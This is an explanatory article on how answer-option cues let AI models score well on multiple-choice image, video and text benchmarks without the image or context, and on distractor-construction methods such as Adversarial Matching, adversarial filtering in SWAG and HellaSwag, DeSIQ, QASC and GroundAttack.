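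The invented images were specific, and the medical ones were often alarming. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose non-existent scans, heart traces and skin photographs, 200 times for each type of image. It reported disease more often than normal findings, and its common answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

Asadi and colleagues then measured how much this behaviour contributes to benchmark scores. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them, and called the ratio the mirage score. Four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images, on average across six benchmarks. The score varied from 60% to 99% between benchmarks and was highest on medical ones.

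These shares are much higher than the 29% from Piercy and colleagues, partly because the mirage score does not subtract chance. If a model scores 80% with the images, random guessing without them gives a mirage score of 62.5% on yes-or-no questions and 31% on four-option questions. One of the six benchmarks, the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD, includes yes-or-no questions, so part of its high mirage score may be due to chance.

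In a second experiment, the researchers trained a small language model that cannot process images on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a large benchmark of chest X-rays. On the held-out test questions, it outperformed all the leading image-capable models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out a year before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have already seen the test questions. The result doesn't show whether the useful patterns were in the options, the questions or the statistics of disease.

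The instructions in a blind test also affect its result. GPT-5.1 scored lower when Asadi and colleagues told it that there was no image and asked it to guess than when they simply left the image out. In the Video-Index audit, Song and colleagues also told their blind models that they would not see the video and should guess, whereas Piercy and colleagues sent only the question and options. If other models behave like GPT-5.1, this instruction lowered the audit's blind scores.

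Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a cleaning method that keeps the questions models can't answer correctly without the image. A later study of mirages used the same criterion to label questions and got worse results than with a stricter one. A model guessing once at random would also have a one-in-four chance of disqualifying a sound four-option question.

### Controlling for length in OmniVCBench

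Benchmark makers can try to prevent such guesses while writing the options. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *OMNIVCBENCH* for 6,077 questions about figures from cell biology papers. Each question has six options, so random guessing would score 16.7% on average.

The distractors are based on mistakes that models made. Several models answered each question in their own words, 12 times each, and a judge model picked out the poor answers. A language model then rewrote them in the style of the correct answer while preserving the error, and a reviewer selected five. Three biologists checked every item, and it stayed in the benchmark only if all three approved it.

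The procedure should remove many cues, but its length rule may introduce one. Each distractor can be up to 25% longer than the correct answer but at most 5% shorter. If distractor lengths were spread evenly over that range, each distractor would be longer than the correct answer five times in six. All five would be longer in about 40% of items, so always choosing the shortest option would score about 40%. The real lengths may cluster near the correct answer's length, which would weaken or remove the cue. A limit of 10% in both directions would avoid the problem.

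### A cue that exists and a cue that a model uses

A model that can answer without the image may still use the image when it has one. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph that shows the colour of a sidewalk, while the question and options already favour "gray". A correct answer to such an item is little evidence of whether the model used the image.

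Items that a model gets wrong without the image are more informative. Song and colleagues report how often the same model was right only with the video or only without it, which shows how often the video corrected a wrong guess. On EgoSchema, the model missed about 170 of 282 items without the video, and the video corrected 120 of them, or 71%. The video clearly helps there, even though EgoSchema has a large blind score in the table from Piercy and colleagues. On HLV-1K, a benchmark of hour-long videos with four options per question, the model missed about 98 of 296 items without the video, and the video corrected 38, or 39%. A model that dropped its first guess and picked at random from the other three options would correct 33%, so the video's benefit on HLV-1K is hard to distinguish from that of a second guess.

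Adding the video can also replace a correct guess with a wrong answer. The blind model had correctly answered 21% of the 9,651 items that the reference model got wrong with the video. On ten benchmarks, total accuracy was lower with the video than without it. A model that repeated its blind answers would not show this pattern. But some of the changes are probably noise. When Song and colleagues reordered the options eight times, Qwen3-VL-8B changed its answer on a median of 37% of items, although its accuracy varied by a median of only five points.

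Another approach is to look inside the model. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, studied responses that two open models gave *with* the image present. They first sorted these responses by comparing them with what the model wrote without the image:

- If both responses gave the same answer in similar words, the response with the image counted as mirage-like.
- If the model without the image said that it could not answer or was unsure, the response with the image counted as not mirage-like.
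- Otherwise, the response was ambiguous, and the researchers left it out.

They then paraphrased questions to find pairs about the same image where only one wording led to a mirage-like response. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal activity, to tell the two kinds of response apart. A simple probe on one type of activity was right on 57% to 75% of responses, against 50% by chance. A probe that used the difference between the two members of a pair reached 71% to 97%. It did best on VQA-RAD, where the question text usually reveals little.

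Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage, but leave causal tests to later work. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it forms an internal picture of something that isn't there. If they are right, cleaning up the options and questions would help only with the first kind.

Their labels may not show whether a model used the video when the answer is easy to guess. Suppose a model sees the man's red ears and grin and answers that he is touched by the present. Without the video, it gives nearly the same answer, because people usually like presents. The response with the video is then labeled mirage-like, even if the model used the man's face. The probes detect an internal difference between responses that resemble a blind answer and responses that don't. That difference may reflect whether the model used the image, but it could also reflect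 how predictable the answer was.

A more direct test changes the image and keeps the text, as Gat and colleagues did when they swapped videos in Social-IQ. If a model still says the man feels touched when the video shows him looking disappointed, it is relying on the text. None of the large audits does this. Shuffled frames and black screens remove information, but they don't contradict the answer a model would likely guess from the text.

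The audits also can't show how much of the blind score comes from sentiment. Claude Opus 5 may also use the tone of the options, but the five rules from Piercy and colleagues measure only length, overlap and similarity. Two more rules, one picking the most positive option and one the most negative, could test for sentiment on the 78 benchmarks where options alone beat chance. Social-IQ, the one video benchmark known to have a strong sentiment imbalance, is not among the 115 that Song and colleagues audited.

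## Using correct answers to other questions as distractors

Benchmark makers can use the correct answer to one question as a distractor for another instead of writing new wrong answers. For example, "He is touched, though a little embarrassed by the attention" could be the correct answer to a question about a man unwrapping a present and a distractor in a question about a man who has just missed a train. Because the sentence is the same in both questions, its length, tone and style can't show whether it is the right option.

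Suppose each answer in a benchmark is the correct option in one item and a distractor in three others. Someone who sees only that answer should give it a probability of 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, of being correct, which is the chance level for four options. If 80% of the correct answers are cheerful, then 80% of the distractors are cheerful too. The same holds for pronouns, exclamation marks and cues that nobody has thought of, so the makers don't need to identify a cue to balance it. Sap and colleagues borrowed about half of the wrong answers in SocialIQA in this way, and Kulgod and colleagues repaired their driving items with the same method.

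Using correct answers to other questions as distractors protects only against cues within a single option. A system can still compare the options and pick the one that differs from the other three, or the only one that suits the question or matches the picture. Most problems with this method have come from these comparisons.

### The swap tests on Social-IQ

Guo and colleagues trained two models on the answer options of Social-IQ, without the questions or videos. One was the LSTM from the original Social-IQ paper, an older kind of neural network that reads text word by word. The other was T5-small, a small pre-trained language model.

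| Benchmark and format | Chance | LSTM | T5-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-IQ, two options | 50% | 59.45% | 100% |
| Social-IQ, four options | 25% | 34.84% | 100% |
| Social-IQ 2.0, four options | 25% | – | 63.35% |

To find out what T5-small had learned, they kept the trained model fixed and changed the answer options in the development set, which was held out for testing. Each of four tests replaced either the correct option or the wrong ones with options from another question.

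| Replacement | Options the model now sees | Two options | Four options | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong option becomes another question's wrong answer | Right and wrong | 97.37% | 99.97% | 59.66% |
| Wrong option becomes another question's right answer | All right | 50.21% | 25.03% | 24.72% |
| Right option becomes another question's wrong answer | All wrong | 49.93% | 23.76% | 23.72% |
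| Right option becomes another question's right answer | Right and wrong | 97.25% | 100% | 62.36% |

In the invented item about the present, with "He is touched" as the right option and "He is angry" as the wrong one, the tests work like this:

- **Changing "He is angry" to "She is jealous of her sister"** removes the contrast between a right answer and the wrong answer written to go with it. T5-small hardly suffered, so it did not depend on that contrast.
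- **Changing "He is angry" to "She wants to leave early"**, the right answer to some other question, leaves two sentences that students wrote as true. T5-small fell to chance, so it had no other means of choosing.
- **Changing "He is touched" to "She is jealous of her sister"** leaves two sentences that students wrote as false. T5-small again fell to chance.
- **Changing "He is touched" to "She wants to leave early"** leaves no option that answers the question. T5-small still picked the replacement almost every time.

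T5-small had learned to separate right answers from wrong ones regardless of the question they belonged to. Guo and colleagues plotted the model's internal representations of the options and found a clear boundary between right and wrong answers.

They expected accuracy on a sound benchmark to stay much the same when only the wrong options change. That is reasonable for a model that can read the question, but this model saw only the options, so it would have scored at chance in all four tests if the options had contained no cues to the answer.

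Sentiment can't produce a perfect score, because some correct answers are negative in tone. Other writing habits don't seem likely to produce one either, because human writers vary. The classifier that detected wrong endings in the Story Cloze Test reached about 72% using hundreds of small differences, while T5-small answered all 762 questions correctly. GPT-3, a far larger model that had not trained on Social-IQ, scored only 58.26% on the two-option items with the question included, and 56.22% after seeing three solved examples. Whatever T5-small used was therefore not obvious from the meaning of the sentences. It could have been a mechanical difference, such as how the benchmark's files store or punctuate the two kinds of answer, but Guo and colleagues did not look for one.

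### DeSIQ and its residue

The repaired benchmark, DeSIQ, replaces every wrong option with the correct answer to another question, in both the training and development sets. The replacements come from a different video in one version and from the same video in another, which makes the options more likely to mention the same people. Guo and colleagues then retrained the models on the options alone.

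| Model and format | Original | DeSIQ, different video | DeSIQ, same video |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, two options | 59.45% | 48.52% | 48.24% |
| LSTM, four options | 34.84% | 27.23% | 27.06% |
| T5-small, two options | 100% | 50.16% | 48.73% |
| T5-small, four options | 100% | 34.15% | 33.53% |
| T5-small, version 2.0, four options | 63.35% | 28.07% | – |

The cue disappears with two options, but with four, T5-small still scores nine points above the 25% expected from guessing. On 762 questions, random guessing would score within about three points of 25%, so chance can't explain the gap.

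One possible cause applies only to items with more than two options. Guo and colleagues describe how they borrowed distractors for two options and say that they treated four options similarly. If an item's three distractors all came from one other question, such as "Why is the woman leaving?", they would all mention the woman and her reasons, and the right answer would be the odd one out. Some of the results fit this explanation. In a second design, which joins the inputs into one sequence, T5-small scored 36.30% from the options when the distractors came from another video and 29.17% when they came from the same video, where the right answer shares its people and setting with the distractors. In the first design, however, the two versions differ by less than a point. Drawing the three distractors from three different questions would show whether this is the cause.

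The training run probably matters as well. When Guo and colleagues gave T5-small the question in addition to the options, its accuracy fell from 34.15% to 27.57%. Adding the question should not stop a model from using a reliable cue in the options. They ran every experiment once, with the same random seed, which fixes a model's starting point and the order of its training data, and they acknowledge that they therefore could not test whether differences are statistically significant. The seed can affect whether a model finds a cue that is already in the options. They also used the loss on the development set to decide when to stop training, then reported accuracy on the same items, which could slightly raise every score.

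At least one run went wrong. When the LSTM received the question, options and transcript as one sequence, it scored 13.17% on two-option items, where chance is 50%. Either the model learned a pattern and applied it in reverse, or the scoring was faulty, for example by counting ties as errors.

A bigger weakness appears once the model can read the question. In the joined design, T5-small scored 62.43% on four-option DeSIQ from the question and options alone, and adding the video raised this only to 72.69%. Borrowing distractors from the same video did not lower the blind score, which was 62.47%. On the repaired version 2.0, the model scored 57.23% blind, 68.93% with the video and 74.13% with the sound instead of the video. A randomly borrowed answer answers a different question, so a model that has read "Why is the woman leaving?" can reject "He feels proud of his son" without watching the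 video. The repair removed the cue in the options but left a large one in the match between question and option.

### Adversarial Matching

A benchmark's makers can avoid this by borrowing only answers that suit the question, but an answer that suits it too well may be correct. *From Recognition to Cognition* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced Adversarial Matching, a method for choosing answers that are relevant to the question but unlikely to be correct. Zellers and colleagues used it to build Visual Commonsense Reasoning, a benchmark of 290,000 questions about 110,000 scenes from films. For each question, such as why one person is pointing at another, a model picks one of four answers and then one of four rationales for the correct answer. People wrote the questions, correct answers and correct rationales, and the wrong options are correct answers and rationales borrowed from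 other questions.

The method works on a pool of questions and their correct answers:

1. A language model, BERT, learns to judge relevance. In training it sees a question with its own answer a quarter of the time and with a random answer otherwise, and predicts which it has received. Its output for question *i* and answer *j* is *R*(*i*, *j*), between 0 and 1.
2. Another model, trained on pairs of sentences in which one does or doesn't follow from the other, estimates *S*(*i*, *j*), the probability that answer *j* means the same as the correct answer *i*. It checks both directions and keeps the higher value, since an answer that merely follows from the correct one would also be true.
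3. A program gives every pairing of a question with another question's answer a weight:

 *W*(*i*, *j*) = log *R*(*i*, *j*) + *λ* log(1 − *S*(*i*, *j*))

4. An algorithm assigns one answer to each question so that the total weight is as high as possible and no answer is used twice.
5. The program repeats the assignment until each question has three distractors. In later rounds, *S* is the highest similarity between the candidate and any option the question already has, which keeps the distractors from repeating one another.

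The one-to-one assignment keeps the answers neutral. If each question took its highest-weighted answer, a vague sentence such as "He is happy" would become a distractor for hundreds of questions, and a model could learn to reject it. With the assignment, every answer appears once as the correct option and three times as a distractor. DeSIQ's random draws achieve this balance only on average.

The number *λ* sets how heavily the method penalises a candidate for resembling the correct answer. Three invented candidates show its effect for the question "How does the man feel about the present?", where the correct answer is that he is touched.

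| Candidate | *R* | *S* | *W* with *λ* = 0.01 | *W* with *λ* = 0.1 | *W* with *λ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He is moved by the gesture" | 0.90 | 0.99 | −0.15 | −0.57 | −4.71 |
| "He is disappointed but hides it" | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.51 | −0.52 | −0.56 |
| "They are late for the train" | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.61 | −4.62 |

With the smallest *λ*, the method chooses a paraphrase of the right answer, which would make the item unfair. At 0.1, it narrowly prefers the option about the disappointed man, but it would have chosen the paraphrase if the similarity model had been only 95% sure that it was one. At 1, the paraphrase has no chance of being chosen. Zellers and colleagues had workers answer 100 items at each of several values and chose 0.1 for answers and 0.01 for rationales, where people scored about 90%. A higher value would have made the items easier for both people and models.

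Visual Commonsense Reasoning refers to people by number, so a program replaced the numbers in each borrowed answer with those of people in the new scene. The researchers also grouped the items by question type and by the pronouns in the answers, and borrowed answers only from within the same group. Otherwise, a model could often have found the right option by ruling out those that referred to a man as "she".

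On the finished benchmark, BERT scored 27.6% from the answer options alone and 26.3% from the rationales alone, against 25% by chance. Zellers and colleagues ran the same test on four video benchmarks with human-written distractors and a chance level of 20%, and BERT scored between 33.8% and 45.8%. Its lowest score was on MovieQA, which has only 9,848 training questions, so they also trained BERT on that many questions from their own benchmark, where it scored 25.5%.

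The remaining 2.6-point margin over chance on the answers is small, but with more than 26,000 test questions it is not luck. Renumbering the people may have caused part of it, because only distractors went through this step and it sometimes produced sentences in which, for example, a person kisses himself. BERT also appears to have scored each option separately in this test, so the result doesn't rule out cues that come from comparing the options.

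Seeing the question raised BERT's accuracy substantially, to 53.8%. The paper's own model, which also used the image, scored 63.8%, and people scored 91%. The text alone therefore gave about three quarters of that model's margin over chance. Judging by T5-small's 62.43% on DeSIQ, the matching hid the answer from a blind model much better than random borrowing did, though the models and subjects differ.

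### Words shared by the question and the right answer

People who answer a question tend to repeat its words, so a distractor borrowed from another question tends to repeat that question's words instead. Ye and Kovashka (2021) show how this gives away the answer in *A Case Study of the Shortcut Effects in Visual Commonsense Reasoning*. In one example, the question is what Person 1 thinks of Person 2's dress, and the correct answer is that Person 1 thinks Person 2 looks stunning in her dress. None of the distractors, such as "She does not approve", mentions a dress. Across the benchmark, the correct option shares the most references to people with the question in 67.8% of answer items and 65.2% of rationale items.

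To measure how much models depended on these references, Ye and Kovashka edited the test options without changing their meaning much. In correct options, they replaced references to numbered people with pronouns. In distractors, they replaced pronouns and references to other people with a reference to the person in the question, so "He used the wrong ingredients" became "Person 2 used the wrong ingredients". Four models lost about 5 points on answers and 6 on rationales when the question concerned one person, and 2 on answers and 1 on rationales when it concerned a group.

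These edits reverse the cue by making the distractors match the question better than the correct answer does. A model that relied entirely on matching references to people would have lost most of its accuracy, but these models still chose the right answer 58.5% to 66.1% of the time. Ye and Kovashka also note that any change to the test data lowers a model's accuracy somewhat. The references to people evidently contributed a modest part of the scores.

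Their other test hides one word in each option, chosen with the help of a trained model to hurt performance most. Three models lost 14 to 15 points on answers, and a fourth, with the same design as the model used to choose the words, lost 32. The average answer has fewer than eight words, so a missing word can matter to a careful reader too. But the hidden words often carried little meaning. About a quarter were references to people, and pronouns, "is" and full stops were also common.

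Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Bias Mitigation in Multiple-Choice Visual Question Answering and Beyond*, counted all shared words and short phrases, not only references to people. The correct answer overlapped most with the question in 66.29% of items, and a distractor did in 29.16%. Always choosing the option with the most overlap would therefore score slightly above the 63.8% that Zellers and colleagues' model reached with the image. This is hard to reconcile with BERT's 53.8%, since BERT could have learned the same rule from more than 200,000 training questions. Wang and colleagues' figures for another benchmark, SNLI-VE, add up to 115%, which is impossible under their formulas. Their finding agrees in direction with Ye and Kovashka's count, but its exact size is doubtful.

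*Do Vision-Language Transformers Exhibit Visual Commonsense?* (2024) likewise attributes part of models' success to a shortcut between question and response, which is strongest for rationales. The study also found that pre-training on large sets of images and text helps little on this benchmark, though it helps a good deal with tasks such as finding images.

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the matching, because neither of its models uses the image. The people who wrote the correct answers could see the image, so a distractor chosen from text alone is more likely than a correct answer to mention something absent from it. To address this, Wang and colleagues add a score for how well a candidate answer matches some region of the image, then have ChatGPT revise the chosen distractors, guided by five examples from human annotators.

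### Borrowing from the same image or from similar questions

In 2017, Chao and colleagues explained why it is hard to borrow a correct answer from elsewhere in a dataset that suits both the question and the image. They began with Visual7W, where a network shown only the answer options scored 52.9%. Visual7W's answers are short, such as "A train", so the same ones recur. In the training set, a typical correct answer was correct 3.6 times and a distractor 7.2 times, but it would have been a distractor 10.7 times if answers had been used evenly. The people who wrote the distractors had invented answers that were seldom correct for any question. A program that only counted how often each option had been right and wrong, and picked the one with the best record, scored 48.73% on the test set. Counting could thus account for up to 85% of the network's margin over chance.

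They concluded that distractors should be as likely as the correct answer to be right somewhere in the benchmark, which borrowing ensures, and set two rules for choosing which answers to borrow:

- A distractor should be plausible given the question alone. To meet this rule, a program takes the correct answers to similar questions about other images.
- A distractor should be plausible given the image alone. To meet this one, a program takes the correct answers to other questions about the same image.

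One distractor can rarely satisfy both. If the question is "What vehicle is pictured?" and the photograph shows a train, the only vehicle in the picture is the right answer. Chao and colleagues therefore gave each item three distractors of each kind, for seven options in all. They did this for Visual7W and for VQA, a larger set of questions about photographs that originally had 18 options per question. Their small neural network then scored as follows:

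| What the network receives | Visual7W, original | Visual7W, same image | Visual7W, similar questions | Visual7W, both kinds | VQA, original | VQA, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | 52.9% | 27.0% | 34.1% | 17.7% | 31.2% | 31.2% |
| Image and options | 62.4% | 27.3% | 55.0% | 23.6% | 42.0% | 34.1% |
| Question and options | 58.2% | 84.1% | 40.7% | 37.8% | 58.0% | 54.4% |
| Everything | 65.7% | 84.1% | 57.6% | 52.0% | 64.6% | 63.7% |
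| *Chance* | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 14.3% | 5.6% | 14.3% |

Taking distractors only from the answers to other questions about the same image makes the benchmark worse. The network scored 84.1% from the question and options alone, and adding the image did not improve its score. For example, if the question is how many dogs there are and the options are "two", "brown", "in the park" and "a frisbee", only one option is a number. DeSIQ's same-video version has a milder form of this weakness, since most of its questions are about feelings and motives and their answers look more alike.

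When distractors are correct answers to similar questions, the options might be "one", "two", "three" and "four". The question then does little to narrow them down, but a model given only the image and options still scored 55.0%.

Using both kinds of distractor weakened both shortcuts on Visual7W, though the network still scored 37.8% without the image. Its margin above chance without the image was 62% of the full network's, down from 82% with the original options. The new distractors helped less on VQA, where many questions have "yes" or "no" as the answer. The only sensible distractor for "yes" is "no", whatever the other five options are. Chao and colleagues found that the improvement was substantially larger when they left these questions out.

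Borrowed answers may also be correct. Chao and colleagues removed candidates that contained the right answer or were contained in it, and used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to remove near-synonyms. The WordNet filter rejects a candidate whose similarity to the right answer is 0.9 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. "Lady" and "woman" score only 0.632, so an item can end up with both, while "cat" and "dog" score 0.857. A threshold low enough to remove "lady" would therefore also remove "dog" as a distractor for "cat", although it is a good one. Other items have more than one correct option because the question is loose. For example, if the question asks what is in the background of a photograph of mountains under a clear sky, both "mountains" and "sky" are fair answers.

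People scored 84.1% on the repaired Visual7W, compared with 88.4% on the original. Chao and colleagues attribute the drop to the greater number of options, seven instead of four. The extra options may account for most of the drop, but ambiguous distractors would also lower scores. On VQA, people did as well on the repaired items (89.0%) as on the originals (88.5%).

### Easy-Options Bias and GroundAttack

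The shortcut from image to option is still common. Zhang, Li and Fernando tested five vision-language models on six image and video benchmarks, giving them the image or video and the options but not the question. The models averaged 51.57%, compared with 61.11% when they also had the question. The researchers call this Easy-Options Bias. To test whether it came from the match between options and image, they had CLIP, a model that rates how well a text describes a picture, choose the best-matching option. CLIP doesn't read questions or reason about scenes, but it averaged 42.1%.

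That supports their explanation that the right answer usually describes something visible and the distractors often don't. It doesn't show how much of the 51.57% comes from the image, because the models could also use cues in the options' wording, and Zhang, Li and Fernando did not run an options-only test.

NExT-QA, a video benchmark with one of the clearest cases of answer-option cues, took its distractors from the answers to similar questions and had people check them. An earlier experiment on Visual7W used the same method, and a network given only the image and options still scored 55.0%. Qwen2.5VL-7B's high score on NExT-QA without the question is therefore unsurprising.

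They call a question biased if at least one of the five models picks the right answer without seeing the question. This is true of 84.86% of NExT-QA questions, but five models guessing independently among five options would reach 67%. The share of questions that all five models answer correctly is more telling. It was 27.17% on NExT-QA, compared with about 0.03% for independent guessing.

Zhang, Li and Fernando's remedy, GroundAttack, gives up borrowing and writes new distractors to suit the image. It combines three models:

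1. A vision-language model describes the image or video in detail.
2. A language model reads the description, the question and the correct answer, and writes 128 wrong answers.
3. A program sorts the wrong answers into four groups by meaning and, using a model of the same type as CLIP, takes the one from each group that best matches the image.

Without the question, the five models scored between 18.41% and 29.82% on the new NExT-QA options, near the 20% expected from guessing, and between 21.67% and 33.13% on MMStar, a benchmark of questions about images. At least for these models, the question has become necessary.

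Accuracy with the question also fell sharply. On NExT-QA, Qwen2.5VL-7B dropped from 79.56% to 50.36%, and DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny dropped from 59.55% to 25.80%, barely above chance. Zhang, Li and Fernando present this as a sign that the new distractors are more confusing. However, some of these distractors may be correct answers, because the selector looks for the candidates that best describe the image, and those are more likely to be true. They acknowledge that they have not tested people on the new items, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from better distractors and how much from unfair ones.

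The selection may also have left a cue that points the other way. Each distractor is the best match to the image out of some 30 candidates, while the right answer is whatever the annotator wrote. A model like the one that selected the distractors may therefore often rate the right answer as the worst match to the image. Without the question, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny scores 18.41%, slightly below chance, as it would if it preferred well-matched options. Having CLIP pick the worst match among the new options would take little computation and show whether the cue exists.

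## Filtering candidate distractors with a model

GroundAttack chooses distractors by how well they match the image, while an older method, adversarial filtering, selects for wording that resembles that of a right answer. Adversarial filtering trains a classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones, replaces the wrong answers that the classifier spots easily, and repeats the process.

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced adversarial filtering for a text benchmark of 113,000 items based on video captions. Each item gives one caption and the opening words of the next, and the system picks the rest from four endings. After "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", the right ending is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", and one distractor has her smiling with someone as the music plays. Most right endings come from the real captions, while a language model wrote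 the distractors. Adversarial Matching instead reassigns existing answers and does not use a training loop.

### The filtering loop

1. A language model writes 1,023 wrong endings for each item. Nine of them become its provisional distractors.
2. The program splits the items at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. It trains a classifier on the 80% to tell real endings from generated ones.
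4. The classifier scores every ending in the other 20%. A distractor counts as easy if it scores lower than the item's real ending. The program swaps two easy distractors for unused candidates that score higher than the ones they replace.
5. The program returns to step 2 with a new random split, and stops when the classifier's accuracy no longer falls.
6. People check the survivors.

The swaps happen only in items outside the training set, because a classifier can memorise the endings it trained on. If it identifies a generated ending in an item it did not train on, that ending probably has a trait common among generated endings.

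SWAG's classifier combined four small models of writing style. One used the length of the text and how predictable a language model found it. The others used the average meaning of the words, short word sequences, and the order of the 100 most common words, with a grammatical category standing in for each rarer word. Over the rounds, the classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Filtering with the length-and-predictability model alone was not enough, and the large drop came only after the other three were added.

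Workers then saw each real ending mixed with five distractors that had passed the filter, labelled every ending likely, unlikely or gibberish, and picked the best two. The real ending was among the best two 73.7% of the time. When it wasn't, the researchers changed or dropped the item. The whole benchmark cost $23,000, or about 20 cents per item.

### A gloomy distractor in two rounds

The invented item about the man and his present shows how the loop can remove a sentiment cue. Suppose that most right answers in the benchmark are cheerful and most generated answers are gloomy. Suppose also that the item has three provisional distractors rather than nine. The scores below, also invented, run from 0 (sounds generated) to 1 (sounds real).

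| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **He is touched, though a little embarrassed by the attention (right answer)** | **0.80** | **0.60** |
| He is angry with his friends | 0.15, out | – |
| He is bored by the party | 0.30, out | – |
| He is happy to be a present | 0.85, stays | 0.50, out |
| He is relieved, though he had hoped for something bigger | 0.82, in | 0.62, stays |
| He is delighted by the wrapping of the attention | 0.75, in | 0.35, out |
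| He is amused that the card has the wrong name on it | – | 0.61, in |
| He is nervous about opening it in front of everyone | – | 0.58, in |

In round 1, the classifier has learned from the other items that gloomy sentences are usually generated. It gives the angry and bored endings low scores, and the program replaces them with two cheerful ones. The same happens across the benchmark, so by round 2 gloomy sentences are no longer a reliable sign of a wrong answer. The retrained classifier relies on other cues, perhaps odd combinations of words, and gives low scores to two cheerful endings that make little sense. The program replaces one of them with the nervous ending, which is possible because a negative tone no longer lowers its score much.

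The loop can therefore correct a sentiment imbalance in either direction. If it left the distractors happier than the right answers, the next classifier would learn to treat cheerful endings as generated, and the swaps would then favor less cheerful distractors. Each round changes only a random fifth of the items, so the process needs many rounds.

People also have to check the final distractors, because a distractor can be arguably true. For example, a man who is embarrassed by the attention may well be nervous about opening a present in front of everyone.

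### Why cues survive

A filter removes only the cues that its classifier can represent. If the classifier in the example used only sentence length, it would give gloomy and cheerful endings of equal length the same score, and the sentiment cue would remain. If all 1,023 candidate endings share a trait that real endings lack, the filter can't remove that cue either, even if the classifier detects it perfectly, because any ending swapped in would have the same trait.

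SWAG had residual cues from the start. The accuracy of Zellers and colleagues' filter had fallen to nearly chance, but the best model they trained on the endings alone still scored about 43%, against 25% by chance. Unlike the filter's four style models, that model represented each word in its context. With the context sentence included, the best system scored 59.2% and people scored 88%. The researchers warned that subtle artifacts probably remained.

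*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT-Large scores 86.7% on SWAG, almost as well as people. It still scores 74.8% when it is trained and tested on the endings alone, and 60.4% when the words in those endings are also shuffled, so it can often pick the right ending from word choice alone.

To find the source of the cues, the researchers ran the loop again with BERT-Large as the classifier. Its accuracy never fell below about 75% on endings from SWAG's old language model, however many swaps the program made, but it fell below 30% on endings from GPT, a stronger generator. A better filter alone could not have repaired SWAG, because BERT could easily distinguish the old generator's endings from real ones.

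### HellaSwag, then and now

HellaSwag, the successor to SWAG, uses GPT to generate distractors and BERT-Large to filter them. Its 70,000 items come from video captions and from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. On release, people scored 95.6% and BERT-Large 47.3%. The best system before BERT scored 59% on SWAG and 33% on HellaSwag.

For WikiHow, the loop worked less well with longer endings, which give the generator more chances to make a detectable mistake. It lowered BERT's accuracy to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three. But people also find longer wrong endings easier to reject, so the researchers settled on two sentences.

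They estimated that reaching human accuracy would take a billion GPU-hours of pretraining unless algorithms improved. Models reached it within four years. LLM Stats' *HellaSwag* page lists GPT-4 at 95.3% and Claude 3 Opus at 95.4%. On LLM Reference's *HellaSwag* page, which tracks scores up to December 2026, the best result is 96.4% in the usual format, where the model sees ten solved examples first. Higher entries, up to 99.1%, use a different format and are not comparable. The benchmark can no longer separate the strongest models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that nearly half of 60 text benchmarks had reached this point.

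Cues account for part of these scores. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) removed the context from HellaSwag's validation items, leaving only the answer options, in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized open model, scored 64.6% on this version and 79.2% on the full items. Across the models they tested, about 68% of predictions stayed the same without the context. In one comparison, all ten models answered the same 18% of items correctly from the endings alone, whereas ten random guessers would almost never all get the same item right.

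Some of these models may have seen the items in training. Chizhov and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because many of the unchanged predictions are wrong, and a model that had memorised the answers would get them right. More likely, models now detect traces of GPT's writing that BERT could not, just as BERT detected traces that SWAG's filter had missed.

### QASC's comparison with random distractors

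The loop takes a lot of compute with a large model, because every round requires training a new classifier. *QASC* (Khot, Clark and colleagues, 2020) used a model to choose distractors without repeated rounds. QASC is a text benchmark of 9,980 science questions, each of which requires combining two facts. People wrote the questions, most with three distractors, and the researchers then expanded the options to eight.

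For each question, they collected about 30 candidates, mostly correct answers to very different questions. They trained two versions of BERT on the questions with different random sets of distractors. They ranked each candidate by how many of the two models scored it above the right answer, and broke ties by how much higher they scored it. The highest-ranked candidates filled the empty distractor slots.

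To see whether this selection mattered, they compared it with adding distractors at random. BERT answered using sentences found in a large collection of text through either one search or two linked searches.

| Options | Chance | BERT, one search | BERT, two searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 25% | 78.2% | 86.4% |
| Eight, with random additions | 12.5% | 74.9% | 83.3% |
| Eight, with additions chosen by the models | 12.5% | 61.7% | 72.9% |

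Doubling the number of options with randomly chosen additions lowered BERT's score by only about three points. Choosing the additions with a model lowered it by another 10 to 13 points, so the selection had a much larger effect than the number of options. But BERT is the same type of model as the two that made the selection, so the table may overstate how much harder the questions became for other systems.

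One finished item suggests that it does. The question asks what forms caverns by seeping through rock and dissolving limestone. The four original options are carbon dioxide in groundwater, oxygen in groundwater, magma in groundwater and pure oxygen. The four that BERT helped choose are "At the peak of a mountain", "underground systems", "basic building blocks of life" and "Something with a head, thorax, and abdomen". A person can reject most of these immediately, because they don't name anything that could seep through rock.

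The additions may also have left a small cue. A simple model that saw only the options and looked for the odd one out scored 18.0% on the 920 test questions. Guessing on that many questions would usually score within about two points of 12.5%, so the 5.5-point gap is unlikely to be luck, although Khot and colleagues describe results at this level as close to random.

### Choosing distractors that fit the image

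A filter that reads only text can't check distractors against the image, and neither can Adversarial Matching. In *Understanding ME?*, Wang, You and colleagues (2022) added a vision-language model to do this. They generated 630,000 extra questions about the film scenes in Visual Commonsense Reasoning to test whether a model that answers the original question also understands the details.

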